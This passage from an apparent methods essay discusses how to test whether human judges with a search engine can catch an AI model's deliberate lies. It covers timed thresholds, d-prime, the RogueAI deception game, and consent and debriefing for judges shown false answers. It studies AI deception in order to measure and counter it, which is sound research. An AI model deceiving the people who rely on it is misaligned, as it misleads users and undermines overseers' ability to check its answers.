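The anchor shows whether the test works. If judges reject 88% of the clumsy deceiver's lies at one minute, they are evidently paying attention and can use the search engine. If they rejected only 55%, a high threshold for model B might just mean the judges were not trying.

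A threshold of 5.8 minutes describes the panel as a whole. An individual judge might need ten seconds or an hour, since by 5.8 minutes some judges may have found a decisive source while others have found nothing.

### Does more time help?

The design assumes that judges do better with more time, but the result from *RogueAI* seems to contradict this. Players who asked all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 56.7% for those who stopped earlier.

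But players chose when to stop, as some interrogators in the Turing tests did, so the hardest games may have been among the longest. That would hide any benefit from asking more questions. The comparison is also imprecise because only 163 of the 415 players used every question. The 95% interval for the difference runs about ten points either way, so asking more could still help or hurt substantially.

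A fairer test would randomly give some players two questions and others eight, and require everyone to use them all. It would need about 1,500 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 60%.

I still think the flat result is a serious warning for tests based on conversation alone. *RogueAI* players had no outside record, so an extra question only gave them another answer from a chatbot that might be lying. The extra answers did contain more of the stylistic clues that distinguished the liar, but players did not seem to use them. Judges with a search engine are in a better position because they can use extra time to find new evidence. But they can also find a page that repeats the false claim, and then extra time might make their judgments less accurate. The worked design can detect this because it assigns the times at random.

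### When there is no threshold

Suppose that a third model's d-prime is 0.10, 0.16, 0.07, 0.13 and 0.12 at the five checking times. Reporting a threshold of "more than eight minutes" would suggest that judges would succeed if they had a little longer, which the data do not support. Even the upper end of the 95% interval for the improvement in d-prime is less than 0.06 per doubling of the checking time. At that rate, judges would need about 14 more doublings to reach a d-prime of 1, or months of checking per answer.

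It would be better to report that these judges, with a search engine and up to eight minutes, had an average d-prime of 0.12 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.19) and showed no sign of improving. The report should also include the fooling rate, the share of true answers rejected at each time, and the result for the anchor. "More than eight minutes" is reasonable only if d-prime is still clearly rising at eight minutes. If judges pass the threshold within 30 seconds, the laboratory should report "less than 30 seconds". The two weak image generators in *HYPE* were similarly at or below 100 milliseconds.

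The laboratory can also vary the resources judges have instead of their time. It could give them a relevant textbook, an expert to consult or the model's records of its own work, and report the least help they need to reach the threshold. Failure by experts with the right documents is much more worrying than failure by members of the public with a search engine. A flat curve could also come from badly written questions that no available source can settle, so the researchers should confirm beforehand that an informed person can check every claim.

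### Consent and debriefing

Judges in this test read about six false answers each, some very convincing, and may leave believing them. They know from the instructions that about half of the answers are false, so they can agree to take part knowing roughly what will happen. Researchers can't give unsuspecting judges that warning without changing what the test measures. They could instead ask people to agree to a study in which some information may be inaccurate or incomplete, have an ethics committee review the plan, and explain the deception fully afterwards. In either test, researchers should avoid false claims that could hurt someone who acted on them before the debriefing, such as a wrong medicine dose.

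In *RogueAI*, players learned which chatbot was the deceptive one immediately after their verdict, and could reread the whole conversation. This is a good way to show people how they were misled, and it was probably enough for a fictional crime. It would not be enough for real facts, because people who know that a chatbot was allowed to lie still don't know which of its statements were false.

In the debriefing, the researchers should give judges a list of all 12 claims, showing which were true and a source for each. The list should include the true claims because a judge who rejected one also leaves with a false belief. At one minute, judges rejected 47% of model B's true answers. The researchers should wait until after the last verdict to share the list, because feedback during the test would teach judges what to look for, as it may have done in *HYPE*.

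People who leave early need the debriefing too. Players abandoned 52 of the 467 *RogueAI* games, and a reveal after the verdict would not have reached them. Most of those players had asked at most one question, so little harm was likely, but someone who leaves the worked test halfway may have read three convincing lies. The page could correct the lies as soon as someone chooses to leave, and the researchers could send the corrections to anyone who closes the window.

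Telling judges that a claim was false may not be enough to change their minds. The researchers could ask them about the same facts at the end of the debriefing and again a week later, and compare their answers with those of people who never saw the false claims. If the judges still believed the false claims more often, the researchers would need to contact them again with a clearer correction.
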